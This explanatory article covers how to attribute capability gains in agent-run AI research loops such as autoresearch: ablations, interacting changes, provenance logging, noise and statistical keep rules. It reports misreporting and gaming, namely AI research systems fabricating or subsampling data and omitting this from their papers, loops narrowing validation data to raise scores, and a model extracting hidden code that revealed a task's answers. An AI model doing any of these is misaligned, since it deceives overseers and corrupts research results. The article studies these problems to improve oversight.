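# Attributing capability gains in automated AI research when changes interact

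## What attribution means in automated AI research

Attribution in AI research means finding out what caused a gain in an AI system's capabilities, and how much each cause contributed. Researchers seldom improve a model one edit at a time. Over a few weeks they change the training data, the code and the network architecture, then find that the model has improved. Working out which edits were responsible is a long-standing problem, and it has become harder since AI agents began running the experiments. An agent is a language model with a harness, meaning the tools, instructions and control code that let it act on its own. It can try hundreds of edits in a weekend, more than any person is likely to study one by one, and the effect of each edit may depend on which others are already in place.

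### The keep-or-discard loop

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a program that lets an agent experiment overnight on the training of a small language model. The agent modifies the training code, trains a model for five minutes, checks whether the result improved, keeps or discards the modification, and repeats. It may edit only one file, which contains the model, the training loop and the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the model's weights). It may not change a second file, which contains the data preparation and the evaluation. The human writes a third file, a page of instructions in plain English. Because each trial lasts five minutes whatever the agent changed, results on one machine are comparable, and about a hundred trials fit into a night.

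Four terms describe any loop of this kind. A *change* is one separable edit to the model, its training code, its data, or the agent that does the research. For example, doubling the batch size, the amount of text the model processes between weight updates, is one change. The *metric* is the number used to judge whether a trial went better. Autoresearch uses validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode a byte of text it did not train on, so lower is better. The *baseline* is the system without the changes under study. The *research log* records the changes the agent tried, the results, and what it kept. *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* (Schmid, 2026) explains that each trial in autoresearch is a commit, a saved snapshot of the code, and that the agent reads the commit history to plan its next trial.

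The agent compares each trial with the best version so far, not with the code it started from. Trial 300, for example, is compared with a version that contains every change the agent kept in the first 299 trials. So the gain logged for each kept change is the improvement it made on top of all the changes kept before it.

### Karpathy's two-day run

Karpathy left a private version of the program running for about two days on nanochat, a compact public codebase for training small chatbots. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. The experiments used a 12-layer model. Karpathy then applied the improvements to a 24-layer model and measured what *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025) calls "time to GPT-2". This is the number of hours that a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips needs to train a model that outperforms GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language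 model, on CORE, a combined score from 22 tests. The time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or about 11%.

There is good evidence that the changes help together. nanochat's *Leaderboard* reports that Karpathy trained the new version five times and got an average CORE score of 0.2690, compared with 0.2565 for GPT-2. Seven runs of the previous version averaged 0.2571, and the best of them reached 0.2677. The new version also trained on less text, 8.7 tokens (word fragments) per model parameter instead of 9.5, which accounts for much of the saved time. The move from 12 layers to 24 gives some reason to think that the agent had not merely fitted its edits to one small model.

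The leaderboard entry has a single commit and a single time for all 20 changes, so how much each one contributed cannot be recovered from it. Together they save 0.22 hours, or roughly 13 minutes. That averages about 40 seconds per change, but there is no reason to expect the changes to contribute equally. One could account for ten of the minutes, and a few could do nothing at all on the larger model, or do slight harm that the rest make up for.

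Schmid names several of the changes, and they differ widely. Some concern attention, the mechanism by which the model weighs earlier words when it predicts the next one. The existing code lacked a multiplier there, so the model spread its attention too thinly, and the setting for how far back some layers look was too conservative. Other changes added regularisation (a restraint on the weights) to a component that had none, or retuned the optimiser and the starting values of the weights. Schmid adds that the run was not a controlled study.

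Records that people set by hand have a milder version of the same weakness. The leaderboard's previous entry cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02, and Karpathy credits a new training dataset. He is probably right, since the gains were immediate and he had tried several other datasets without success. But the entry also reduced the number of layers from 26 to 24 and raised the amount of text per parameter, so the 0.74-hour reduction is the combined result of these changes.

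The usual way to find a change's share of the gain is an *ablation*, an experiment that removes or reverts one or more changes to see what they contributed. Someone could take out the attention multiplier, retrain the 24-layer model, and see how much of the gain disappears. Doing so once for each of the 20 changes would take about 36 hours of training and cost less than $900 at the price Karpathy quotes for the machine, around $24 an hour. That is affordable for nanochat, but retraining a large commercial model even once can be too expensive. Even with unlimited money, 20 single ablations might not give shares that add up to the total gain.

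### When changes work only together

A door with two locks opens only when both are unlocked. If someone starts with both locked and tests the effect of unlocking each one alone, neither appears to matter. If they start with both unlocked and relock each one alone, each appears responsible for the entire effect. Both sets of measurements are correct, but the shares add up to 0% in the first case and 200% in the second.

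An *interaction* is the amount by which the joint effect of changes differs from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose one change alone saves four minutes of training and another alone saves three. If the two together save seven, there is no interaction. If they save ten, the interaction is plus three. If they save only four, it is minus three, as one would expect when both repair the same fault. The size of an interaction, and sometimes whether there is one, depends on the scale used, such as minutes saved or percentages, so formal measures require choosing a scale first.

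Interactions like this are ordinary. One appears on the nanochat leaderboard in February 2026, before the agent's run. Karpathy had tuned the batch size to half a million tokens on a 12-layer model, then found that a 26-layer model did better with a million, so the value of doubling the batch depends on the model's depth. The agent's own changes may interact too. For example, the multiplier that sharpens attention could well help more once the attention window is wider, because a layer that attends further back has more words to spread its attention over. This is a guess based on how the mechanism works, and testing it would require an experiment with all four combinations (neither change, each one alone, and both).

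The keep-or-discard loop also affects which interactions can appear in a log. A loop that strictly discards every change that doesn't improve the result tends to miss pairs of changes that help only together. In the example of the door with two locks, an agent would unlock the upper lock, see no improvement, lock it again, and then do the same with the lower one. It would open the door only if it tried both in one trial, or if a noisy measurement made the first look useful and the agent kept it. The loop can still find changes whose benefits overlap, and changes that help a little alone but much more once a later change is added.

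### What would have happened otherwise

Attributing a gain to a change means claiming that the same system would have performed worse by a specific amount without that change. The claim is counterfactual because it concerns a case that did not occur. An ablation tests it by removing the change and measuring the resulting system. A research log contains only what did occur, in order, and that order is not enough to determine how much each change contributed.

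The gain logged for a change can depend on when the agent tried it. For example, changes A and B might repair the same fault, so that either alone would save four minutes and both together would also save four. If the agent tries A first, the log will show a four-minute saving for A and none for B, which the agent discards. If it tries B first, B gets all the credit, though the final speed is the same. Timing also matters for discarded changes in general, since an idea that failed at trial 30 might have worked at trial 400, on top of everything the agent had added by then.

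The word "without" is also ambiguous. An overseer can remove one change from the finished system and leave the rest alone, or return to the point in the run where the agent made the change, forbid it, and let the agent continue from there. The results may differ greatly. An agent that can't use its first idea may find a substitute twenty trials later, in which case the change matters a great deal to the finished system but hardly at all to how far the research got. Explaining why a model is capable requires the first comparison, while finding out whether progress would have stopped requires the second.

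### Two questions about the same progress

The causes discussed so far are technical changes that may have produced a *capability jump*, a rise in a measured capability that is large compared with the measurement noise. Attribution can also concern who or what did the research. When a developer's models improve faster than before, some of the speed may come from AI agents, some from more computing power, and some from a larger or better staff. Isolating the AI's contribution would require a comparison with the same company, with the same people and chips but without the AI, which was not observed.

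The first question about Karpathy's 13-minute gain is how to divide it among the 20 changes. The second is what the agent added to two days of computing and to the work of Karpathy, who had written and tuned the code, chosen the metric and moved the results to the larger model. Kahn reports that critics in effect disputed the agent's contribution, saying Karpathy had done little more than rediscover part of AutoML, a family of automated search methods that AI labs have used for years. If they are right, much of the gain would have come from the same computing power without a language model. Karpathy replied that older methods were far weaker, because a language model can write arbitrary code and learn from its previous experiments. That is plausible for new pieces of code but less so for retuned settings, which an ordinary search can also find. Running an older method on the same computing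 budget would give better evidence than either argument.

The AI company Prime Intellect has published a comparison of different agents on one task. Each agent tries to cut the number of training steps that a small GPT model needs to reach a fixed level of error, starting from a baseline of 3,250 steps. The agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra got down to 3,214 steps, and the one using Kimi K2.7 got down to 3,240. The two language models ran in different harnesses, so it is unknown how much of the difference is due to the models themselves.

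The stakes are higher when the subject is a leading developer. Kahn points out that Karpathy's agent was not improving itself but adjusting the training of a different and much smaller model. Karpathy nevertheless expects every frontier lab to adopt the method, with swarms of agents that tune small models and pass the best ideas up to larger ones. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, addresses the second question for one such lab. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic now improves its models at roughly twice its earlier pace and, tentatively, that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

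Safety teams inside a developer need to attribute gains because their own rules can depend on the cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's policy has a threshold for progress that is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and plausibly due to AI rather than to computing power or other inputs. Outside evaluators check such judgments, and in May METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Regulators have to decide what counts as AI-driven self-improvement before they can write rules for it, and forecasters want to know whether the acceleration will compound.

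## Recording changes so that they can be undone and rerun

Every ablation starts from an exact copy of the finished system, so the research log needs enough detail to rebuild that system months later. A list of kept changes and their scores is enough to follow an agent's progress, but not to retrain a model. The log also needs the *provenance* of each result, meaning the code, data, settings, random seed and parent run it came from, and who or what proposed the change.

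### What to record for each trial

The table lists the items that investigators will need later, including the parent run and the random seed. The parent run is the run whose version the agent modified. The random seed is a number that fixes chance elements of training, such as the model's starting weights.

| Item | Test that is impossible without it |
|---|---|
| Exact code difference | Removing this change alone, or adding it to another version |
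| Parent run | Measuring the gain over the version the agent started from, or restarting the search from that point |
| Data version | Telling the effect of the change from the effect of different training data |
| Settings in force during the run | Checking that the change took effect |
| Random seeds | Repeating the run exactly, to confirm that this code gave this score |
| Software and hardware | Separating a faster algorithm from a faster library or chip |
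| Compute used | Comparing versions at equal cost |
| Evaluation version | Comparing scores from different weeks |
| Failed and discarded trials | Working out how many attempts each success took, or retrying a rejected idea later |
| Proposer (a person, or an agent with its model and harness) | Dividing credit between people, agents and models |

Rerunning a change requires more than a saved commit. AI Engineer's *Autoresearch and Automated Experimentation* points out that a commit identifies the source code but not the data or the environment the code ran in, and that a seed controls only part of the randomness.

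Even the code may not show which settings a trial used. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (Wong, 2026) describes a harness in which a supervising program, not the agent, runs each trial, decides whether to keep the change and writes the record. In one mode of a classification task, the training script took its batch size from the environment and ignored the value in the file. Some agents kept proposing new batch sizes, but these edits had no effect. Someone who read only the code differences would conclude that the agents had tested the batch size thoroughly.

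Wong's records also contain a hash of the editable files (a short code that changes whenever the files do), computed just before each trial. In a comparison of three kinds of agent memory, all 15 campaigns should have started from the same file. The hashes revealed that a reset had failed, so Wong reran all 225 trials. In another task, adapted from Karpathy's autoresearch, all 120 trials by agents without memory of earlier trials failed. Wong could not confirm from the stored hashes that every run had started from the same state, and therefore draws no conclusion about whether the lack of memory caused the failures.

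### Runs as a graph

The World Wide Web Consortium's *PROV-DM* (2013) provides a standard vocabulary for provenance records. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a dataset or a score. An *activity*, such as a training run, takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. Named relations connect entities, activities and agents into a graph.

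As an invented example, suppose that in trial 212 an agent doubles the attention window of a small language model, sees a better score and keeps the change. The record might look like this:

| Item | PROV type | Relation to other items |
|---|---|---|
| Code version 198 | entity | best version before the trial |
| Edit 212: attention window from 512 to 1,024 tokens | entity | *wasAttributedTo* the research agent |
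| Code version 212 | entity | *wasDerivedFrom* code version 198 and edit 212 |
| Training run 212: seed 7, five minutes on one H100 | activity | *used* code version 212 and dataset version 3 |
| Model 212 | entity | *wasGeneratedBy* training run 212 |
| Evaluation run 212 | activity | *used* model 212 and evaluation version 2 |
| Score 212: 0.968 bits per byte, against 0.971 for version 198 | entity | *wasGeneratedBy* evaluation run 212 |
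| Research agent | agent | *actedOnBehalfOf* the engineer who launched it |

Because the agent kept the change, the code of the next trial derives from version 212. If the agent had discarded it, no later version in the graph would derive from it. To rerun the trial, an engineer looks up everything the two activities used. To undo the change in the finished system, they follow the derivation links back to edit 212 and reverse it. If a later edit rewrote the same lines, they have to reverse edit 212 by hand.

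The graph records ancestry, which does not establish contribution. In W3C's example, an artist mixes a paint but never applies it to the canvas, so the act of painting used the paint but the picture does not derive from it. Even a correct derivation link does not show how much the source contributed to the result. Edit 212 would have the same place in the graph if it did nothing and the better score was luck.

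The 2013 standard has no types for prompts or for calls to a language model. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. An *AIAgent* is a kind of agent, an *AgentTool* is one use of a tool such as a code editor, and an *AIModelInvocation* is one call to a model. Each call uses a *Prompt* and an *AIModel* (the model's name, provider and settings) and generates *ResponseData*. In the example, an overseer could start from edit 212, find the tool use that made it, and read the prompt and reply that led to it. Other types record the machine that each task ran on and the processor, GPU and disk use.

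Souza and colleagues demonstrated the extension on a workflow that imitates metal 3D printing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, so its use in AI research has yet to be shown. Their software records only the agent's ID and name, so an overseer who wanted to test changes to the agent itself would have to add the version of its harness. A later section describes Organon, which records an agent's self-revisions. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) notes that PROV cannot directly express that a result supports or contradicts a claim. If the agent writes that the wider window helped, for example, PROV has no built-in way to record that the score supports that sentence.

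Many teams use an experiment tracker, such as MLflow or Weights & Biases, to store the results of each run. Wong notes that trackers record a run only after it exists, so an edit that the harness rejects before training leaves no entry. This is a reason to supplement a tracker rather than replace it. Flowcept, the software that Souza and colleagues extended, can take in data from MLflow.

### The agent's explanations as evidence

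A log mixes evidence of very different strength. A code difference captured by version control leaves little doubt about what the agent edited. A score is good evidence of how a version performed, provided that the agent could not alter the evaluation. As AI Engineer observes, Autoresearch's ban on editing the evaluation file is only an instruction, which does not prove that any access control enforces it. In *Athanor* (2026), a system whose agents experiment with further training of existing models, the evaluator runs outside the agents' sandbox. Wong's harness checks each edit before training and rejects any that touches a protected file. When Wong forced one such edit as a test, the harness blocked it and recorded the attempt.

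The agent's own account of its work is much weaker evidence. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two systems that run experiments and write papers about them. In one test, the researchers deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so a sound method should have scored no more than about 80% or 70%. One system, The AI Scientist v2, reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. In those runs it had subsampled the data or made up its own, and it sometimes left this out of its papers. The other system, Agent Laboratory, also invented a dataset in one run. It recorded in its log that it did so for faster prototyping, but did not mention the substitution in the finished paper.

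Luo and colleagues then had a language model check the systems' work for methodological flaws. When the model saw only the paper, its verdicts were right 51% of the time, which is about chance. When it also had the logs and code, they were right 74% of the time. An auditor therefore needs the full log, although about a quarter of the verdicts were wrong even with it.

The explanations recorded with changes can also mislead. An explanation such as "the wider window lets the model use more context" is a claim about a counterfactual, but the agent that wrote it had seen only one comparison. It could write an equally fluent explanation for a gain that was due to noise. Labels call for the same caution. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) logs every attempt by an automated research loop with a verdict, but the verdict is the agent's own classification, and the paper does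 not treat it as a primary result.

Explanations are still worth keeping because they suggest which changes to test together. For example, an agent might write that it widened the window because an earlier edit had sharpened attention. Explanations are more useful when the log shows that they were written before the result. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), the agent had to record its motivation and the exact change before submitting each experiment, and its interpretation afterwards. A reader can therefore tell what it predicted from what it worked out with hindsight.

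### Finding the decisions in a long log

A complete log can still be very hard to read. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who use AI agents daily or nearly so. Their typical runs lasted from a few minutes to more than 19 hours. Making sense of the output took from half an hour to more than two hours, and for the person with the shortest runs it took at least as long as the run itself. All 12 had trouble reconstructing what the agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that the agent had limited a sample to 20 items instead of 2,000. For another, one incorrect if-statement ruined an entire experiment, and they caught it only because the result looked suspicious to an expert in the field.

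The team then built a tool, also called Atlas, that displays a run as a tree. The research goal is at the root, and the branches show which directions the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out, and the recorded reason for each. Fourteen researchers reviewed one run in Atlas and another in an ordinary workspace with a chat window and a file viewer. On a seven-point scale, their median rating for how well they could understand the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without it. Their median workload rating, on a 20-point scale, was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 without it. The chat window contained the same deferred and rejected options, so the benefit seems to come from the layout. Three of the 14 found it easier to keep their place in the ordinary workspace.

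These are people's impressions after about 20 minutes with each tool. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether anyone found more errors. The tree also relies on the agent's own account of its work. Atlas's prompt requires the agent to list two or three deferred options when it chooses a direction, so the agent may have named some only to meet that requirement. Six participants kept using the tool for about a week. One of them learned from the tree that an experiment had failed to fetch its dataset, after the chat summary had suggested that it ran successfully.

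The deferred branches also help with attribution. An overseer who wants to know whether progress would have stopped without a particular change can look there for substitutes the agent might have tried next.

### Common defects and how far they can be repaired

Combining several edits in one commit, as with the 20 nanochat changes, is probably the easiest defect to repair, because the code survives and an engineer can split it into separate edits. The commit does not preserve the order in which the agent made the edits or the score after each. Some edits cannot be split, such as a new setting and the code that reads it, so it makes sense to treat them as one change. Safdar and Saadeldin avoided the problem by allowing one change per experiment and one experiment at a time, but this was slow, and their agent needed about ten weeks for roughly a hundred experiments.

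A silent change to the evaluation is more serious, because it can make scores jump when the model has not improved. If the trained models still exist, an engineer can repair the damage fully by scoring them all again with one version of the evaluation. If the raw outputs survive, reanalysing them may be enough. AI Engineer describes such a case at A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory, where a manual reanalysis in 2026 confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive. If only the scores remain, someone can rebuild one version, test it under both evaluations and use the difference as a correction. This relies on the strong assumption that the new evaluation shifts every version's score by the same amount.

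The gains logged on two branches may not add up to the gain of the merged version, because each branch's gains were measured without the other's changes. If the common ancestor and both branches survive, an engineer can compare them with the merged version and find the interaction between the branches, though not which edits cause it. In Git, the usual version-control program, an ordinary merge keeps links to both parents. A squash merge combines a branch's changes into one new commit with no link to the branch, so the branch's history survives only if somebody keeps the branch. Code history can also miss connections between branches. For example, Athanor's agents can fetch each other's *checkpoints*, the saved weights of a model, so one agent's change can reach another's model without a code merge.

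Failed trials that are missing from the log are the hardest to recover. Wong set a loop to log only successful trials, and 43 of 50 trials were missing from its log. That share is not an estimate of typical losses, because Wong chose this setting and chose one task on which every trial failed. The log for that task was empty, just as it would have been if nobody had run the experiment. Job schedulers and bills may still show how many trials took place, and the agent's transcripts may contain the missing edits. Someone needs those edits to rerun the trials, and if they are lost, at most the number of trials can be recovered, though often that is lost too.

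Most of the record can be missing. In Wong's main experiments, the supervising program kept only about a sixth of 1,445 changes. Restricting the harness to adding log entries protects the log well, but other software may still delete the file. After the failed reset, Wong's rerun scripts deleted the faulty logs, so outsiders cannot examine them.

### Full records, summaries and checkpoints

The text of every trial is small enough to keep. If the code diff, settings, hashes and scores take up 20 kilobytes per trial, a run of 700 trials needs 14 megabytes. Agent transcripts are longer but still only text. Checkpoints need much more space. A model with a billion parameters takes about two gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so keeping one checkpoint for each of the 700 trials would take 1.4 terabytes, and frontier models are far larger.

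A research loop can discard its models and keep what it needs to rebuild them. The loop in *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* commits the training script, the list of input features and the metrics at every iteration, then overwrites the fitted model. Rerunning an old commit recreates the model and also checks that the result is reproducible. This makes sense when training takes little compute. Safdar and Saadeldin's programme used about 2,400 GPU-hours for some 130 substantial runs, an average of 18 each, and the longest took six days. For such runs, storing a checkpoint may well cost less than retraining.

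Summaries and checkpoints are a poor basis for attribution without the rest of the record. A checkpoint allows new tests of an old model, but it does not identify the edits that made the model better. Reverting a line of code also does not remove a change from the weights. If later trials started from that checkpoint, undoing the change means retraining each of them in turn. A summary may name the edit, but it cannot be run. *XScientist* (2026), which proposes a version-controlled format for long research projects, adds that when a claim is not linked to specific evidence, later edits can remove its support without anyone noticing.

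A reasonable compromise is to keep the text record of every trial, but checkpoints only for kept versions and for runs that would take a lot of time or compute to repeat. Security needs, or a legal duty to keep or disclose logs, may require keeping more. Published records tend to contain less than this. Wong released the logs of all 1,445 trials, which are enough to recompute every reported count, but left out the files containing the edits and the raw output. Anyone else who wanted to rerun one of the kept changes would have to reconstruct it from the agent's description.

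## Checking that a jump is real before explaining it

A capability jump in a research log can be partly or entirely noise, in which case ablations would look for the causes of something that did not happen. Before paying for any ablations, an overseer can make four checks, in this order:

1. Confirm that the evaluation did not change during the run.
2. Train the versions from before and after the jump again, several times each, with fresh random seeds.
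3. Compare the two versions in pairs, under the same conditions.
4. Score both on data that the agent never used to decide what to keep.

### Why the best score rises when nothing improves

Progress charts for automated research usually show the best score so far, so the curve never falls. Suppose an agent makes 700 changes that have no effect, such as renaming variables, and scores each version once. The scores then differ only by noise. The first trial has a one in two chance of beating the baseline, the second has a one in three chance of setting a new record, and the 99th has a one in a hundred chance. Over all 700 trials, the agent would set about six records. If the noise follows a bell curve, the best score would end up about three standard deviations above the true level, where a standard deviation is the typical distance between a single score and the average of many. Most of the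 records come early, so the curve climbs quickly and then flattens, just as it does in real research with diminishing returns.

An agent that reruns the best version for every comparison will keep far more useless changes than one that uses the best version's stored score. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, study how to pay contributors to public research contests. They point out that with one run of each version and no required margin, a useless change passes half the time. In their own training runs, a change that only renamed a variable passed 8 times out of 20. A stored score lets fewer useless changes through, but if it came from a lucky run, it also makes it harder for later, useful changes to pass.

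### False keeps and inflated gains

Requiring a margin helps, but some useless changes still pass. Suppose the agent keeps a change only if it beats the baseline by at least two standard errors, where the standard error is the standard deviation of the measured difference. A useless change would pass by chance about 2.3% of the time, so the agent would keep about 16 out of 700. Each of the 16 is a *false keep*, a change with no real benefit that the agent kept because of noise. This example is hypothetical and not an estimate for Karpathy's run, which also had 700 trials.

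The number of useless changes that pass can be much higher or lower if the baseline's score comes from a single run. Fewer than two of the 700 would pass if that run scored exactly at the baseline's true average, but about 140 would if it scored two standard deviations too low. Measuring the baseline several times before the search starts reduces this error and takes little compute.

Selection also inflates the logged gains of changes that do help. A measured gain is the true gain plus noise, and the agent keeps a change only when its measured gain is large enough. Changes with positive noise pass more often, so the noise in the kept changes is positive on average. The table shows the size of this bias under the two-standard-error rule, with all gains in standard errors.

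| True gain | Chance that the agent keeps the change | Average logged gain if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.4 |
| 1 | 16% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 3 | 84% | 3.3 |
| 4 | 98% | 4.1 |

When a change is kept because it scored well in a run, luck in that run tends to inflate its logged gain. An overseer could hardly distinguish a kept change that is useless from one worth a full standard error by their logged gains, though the logged gain is nearly right when the true gain is large. New runs of a kept change avoid this bias, provided that the overseer leaves out the original run. The same applies to a jump that someone picks out of a chart because it is the largest.

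### How many runs a comparison needs

Much of the noise arises in training or in the agent's search, so repeating only the evaluation is not enough. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran an unchanged fine-tuning recipe with different seeds, which changed some starting weights and the order of the training data. The results show how much scores differ without any improvement. The variance between training runs was about twice the variance from the choice of test questions, which most published error bars are based on.

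Agents that optimise software show a similar pattern. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) froze the final programs from earlier runs by two models and judged each program twice more. Differences between judgments accounted for about a third of the variance between independent runs, and differences in the agents' search accounted for the rest. With three runs per model, this is a very imprecise estimate of the split. Still, the standard deviation between runs was 2.5 to 4.4 points, so a lead of a few points in single runs is weak evidence that one agent is better.

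A standard formula gives the number of runs needed for each version:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the versions are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the *power*) of detecting a difference of size δ. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation takes about 16 runs of each version. Detecting half that difference takes about four times as many, or 63. On Accelerate Bench, detecting a three-point difference would need about 11 runs per agent at the smaller standard deviation and 34 at the larger.

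The formula assumes that σ is known. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), which examines benchmarks for a tool used to interpret language models, shows the effect of estimating σ instead. If researchers estimate it from five runs, two single-run scores must differ by about 3.9 standard deviations for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level, compared with 2.8 if σ is known exactly.

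With five-minute trials, checking a jump by running each version 16 times takes only 2 hours and 40 minutes on one machine, but doing the same for all 700 changes would take 78 days. A sensible compromise is to test every change once and repeat only the promising ones. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a framework that works this way. The framework measures the seed noise before it credits any improvement, gives each trial a provisional verdict from one seed, and credits the best run only if the gain exceeds the noise on further seeds. For a frontier model, even a second training run may cost too much, and the overseer may have to estimate the noise from smaller models.

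### Comparing versions in pairs

Some noise affects both versions alike. For example, an easy set of test questions raises both scores, and a busy machine slows both programs. If both versions are tested on the same questions or under the same conditions, subtracting one score from the other removes this noise. The number of pairs needed is about 16 × (1 − ρ) × (σ/δ)², where ρ is the correlation between the paired scores. With a correlation of 0.75, four pairs give as much information as 16 separate runs of each version, but with no correlation, pairing doesn't reduce the number of runs needed.

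Using the same test questions usually produces a strong correlation. Using the same training seed may not, because changing the model's shape also changes which random numbers each weight gets. The correlation is worth measuring on a few pairs before relying on it.

When the metric is speed, the order of the runs also matters, because a machine that heats up and slows down will favour whichever version ran first. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) notes that timing variation can make an unchanged program appear faster, and therefore uses nine paired trials in alternating order. *BOXBOX* (2026), a system whose agents revise their own harness, adopted a similar rule after a mistake. A code change had again looked promising after one fast run, even though earlier reviews had warned about warm-up effects and uncontrolled order. The new rule requires the agent to warm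 up both versions in the same way, alternate between them, and compare medians and spread.

### Scoring on data the agent did not use

New seeds and pairing do not remove every false gain. An agent that tries hundreds of edits against the same 40 test questions will probably find some that raise the score on those questions but on few others. The false gain may well reappear every time the overseer retrains the model with new seeds and scores it on the same 40 questions, so exposing it requires new questions.

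*The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) observes that most automated research systems use one score both to steer the search and to certify the result, and it argues for a protected validator outside the search. Experiments in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) show what such a validator can catch. Their agent does household tasks in a text-based environment and edits its own weights between stretches of work. It compares each edited version of itself with the unchanged version on the same practice tasks and seeds, and the system reports any difference within two standard errors as noise. Before keeping an edit, the agent gets one confirmation test on 256 tasks that it could not use during the search.

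In the second of four sessions, the agent found an edit that reduced the share of steps wasted on replies with no action. The share fell by 6.3 percentage points on the reserved tasks and by 6.4 on another set not used in any session. In the fourth session, an edit seemed to raise the number of completed practice tasks, but there was no improvement on the reserved tasks, so the agent withdrew the edit.

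A reserved set is useful only while nobody searches against it. If the agent had kept testing edits on the 256 reserved tasks until one passed, those tasks would gradually have become practice tasks. An overseer who expects to check several jumps needs several reserved sets, or one large enough to divide.

### A stricter rule for keeping changes

The loop can apply a statistical test before it keeps a change. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compared such tests with the usual greedy rule, which keeps any change that raises the score. The agents were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Their weights stayed fixed, and in each round another language model proposed an edit to their standing instructions. The agents then attempted the same 40 school mathematics problems with and without the edit. ZayxShawn also checked each kept edit on 120 other problems and counted it as false if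 accuracy on those problems did not rise.

In the more realistic of two experiments, the agents' answers varied randomly and no large improvement was available. Greedy agents kept between 13.3 and 20.7 edits per run, depending on the model, and 72 to 100% of these were false. With any of three statistical rules, the agents kept fewer than one edit per run. The greedy rule lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 4.9 points. The largest model had no net loss, although every edit it kept was false. False edits like the largest model's do little harm to performance, but they fill the log with changes that should not be credited with any gain.

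There were only three runs per condition, and each of the 120 problems is worth 0.8 points, so the check could have missed some very small gains. Including those gains might lower the share of false edits somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain most of the gap between the rules.

PACE uses an *anytime-valid* test, one whose error rate holds no matter when the experimenter stops. An ordinary 5% test loses its guarantee if someone looks after every result and stops as soon as the numbers look good. PACE avoids this by treating the comparison as a series of bets:

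1. Ignore every problem that both versions get right or both get wrong.
2. Start with one unit of money. On each remaining problem, bet half of the current amount that the new version is the one that got it right. A win multiplies the money by 1.5, and a loss halves it.
3. Keep the change as soon as the money reaches 20 units. If the problems run out first, reject it.

If the new version is no better, the bets are fair at best, so the average amount of money never exceeds one unit. At most one such test in 20 can then ever reach 20 units, because otherwise the average would be higher than one. Eight wins in a row are enough to keep a change, but a single loss raises the requirement to ten wins. Stopping early also reduces the number of evaluations. In the other experiment, where ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction for the agents to remove, PACE needed about 18% fewer evaluations than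 the greedy rule, and the removal was the only change it kept.

The test misses small gains. When each bet stakes half the money, the total tends to shrink unless the new version wins more than about 63% of the problems on which the two versions disagree. A change that wins 55% is a real improvement but will usually fail the test, no matter how many problems there are. Smaller bets could detect it, but only with many more problems. When ZayxShawn planted a milder handicap, so that removing it was worth about 18 points, agents using PACE gained 14. Greedy agents gained all 18, but 17% of the edits they kept were false. ZayxShawn advises using a looser threshold or more test problems when missing an improvement is worse than keeping a useless change.

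The guarantee also applies to each change separately, so a 5% limit allows up to 35 false keeps on average over 700 useless changes, more than the 16 in the earlier example. To lower that limit to one false keep, the agent would have to wait until the money reached 700 units, which takes 17 wins in a row. PACE therefore makes a final check on reserved data less necessary but does not replace it.

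### Confirming that the evaluation stayed the same

A score can rise because the test became easier. If the log contains a hash of the evaluation files for every trial, comparing the hashes takes seconds, so an overseer may as well do it before rerunning any trials. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) warns that research loops with a single score can raise it by changing seeds or narrowing the validation data. The paper's system records each experiment's prediction and outcome on a card that nobody can edit afterwards.

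The code that runs a test, called the harness, matters as much as the questions. IT之家's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026) reports an example from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which models have to work out unfamiliar games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed the history instead, the same model scored 38.3%. Anyone who didn't know the harness had changed would think the model had improved greatly. If the harness is part of the system under study, the gain is real, but it should be attributed to the harness.

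Scoring rules can have a similar effect. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol performs software tasks, and found that the result depended heavily on how METR scored the model's cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. A later version could score higher because it cheats more, or because evaluators catch less of the cheating.

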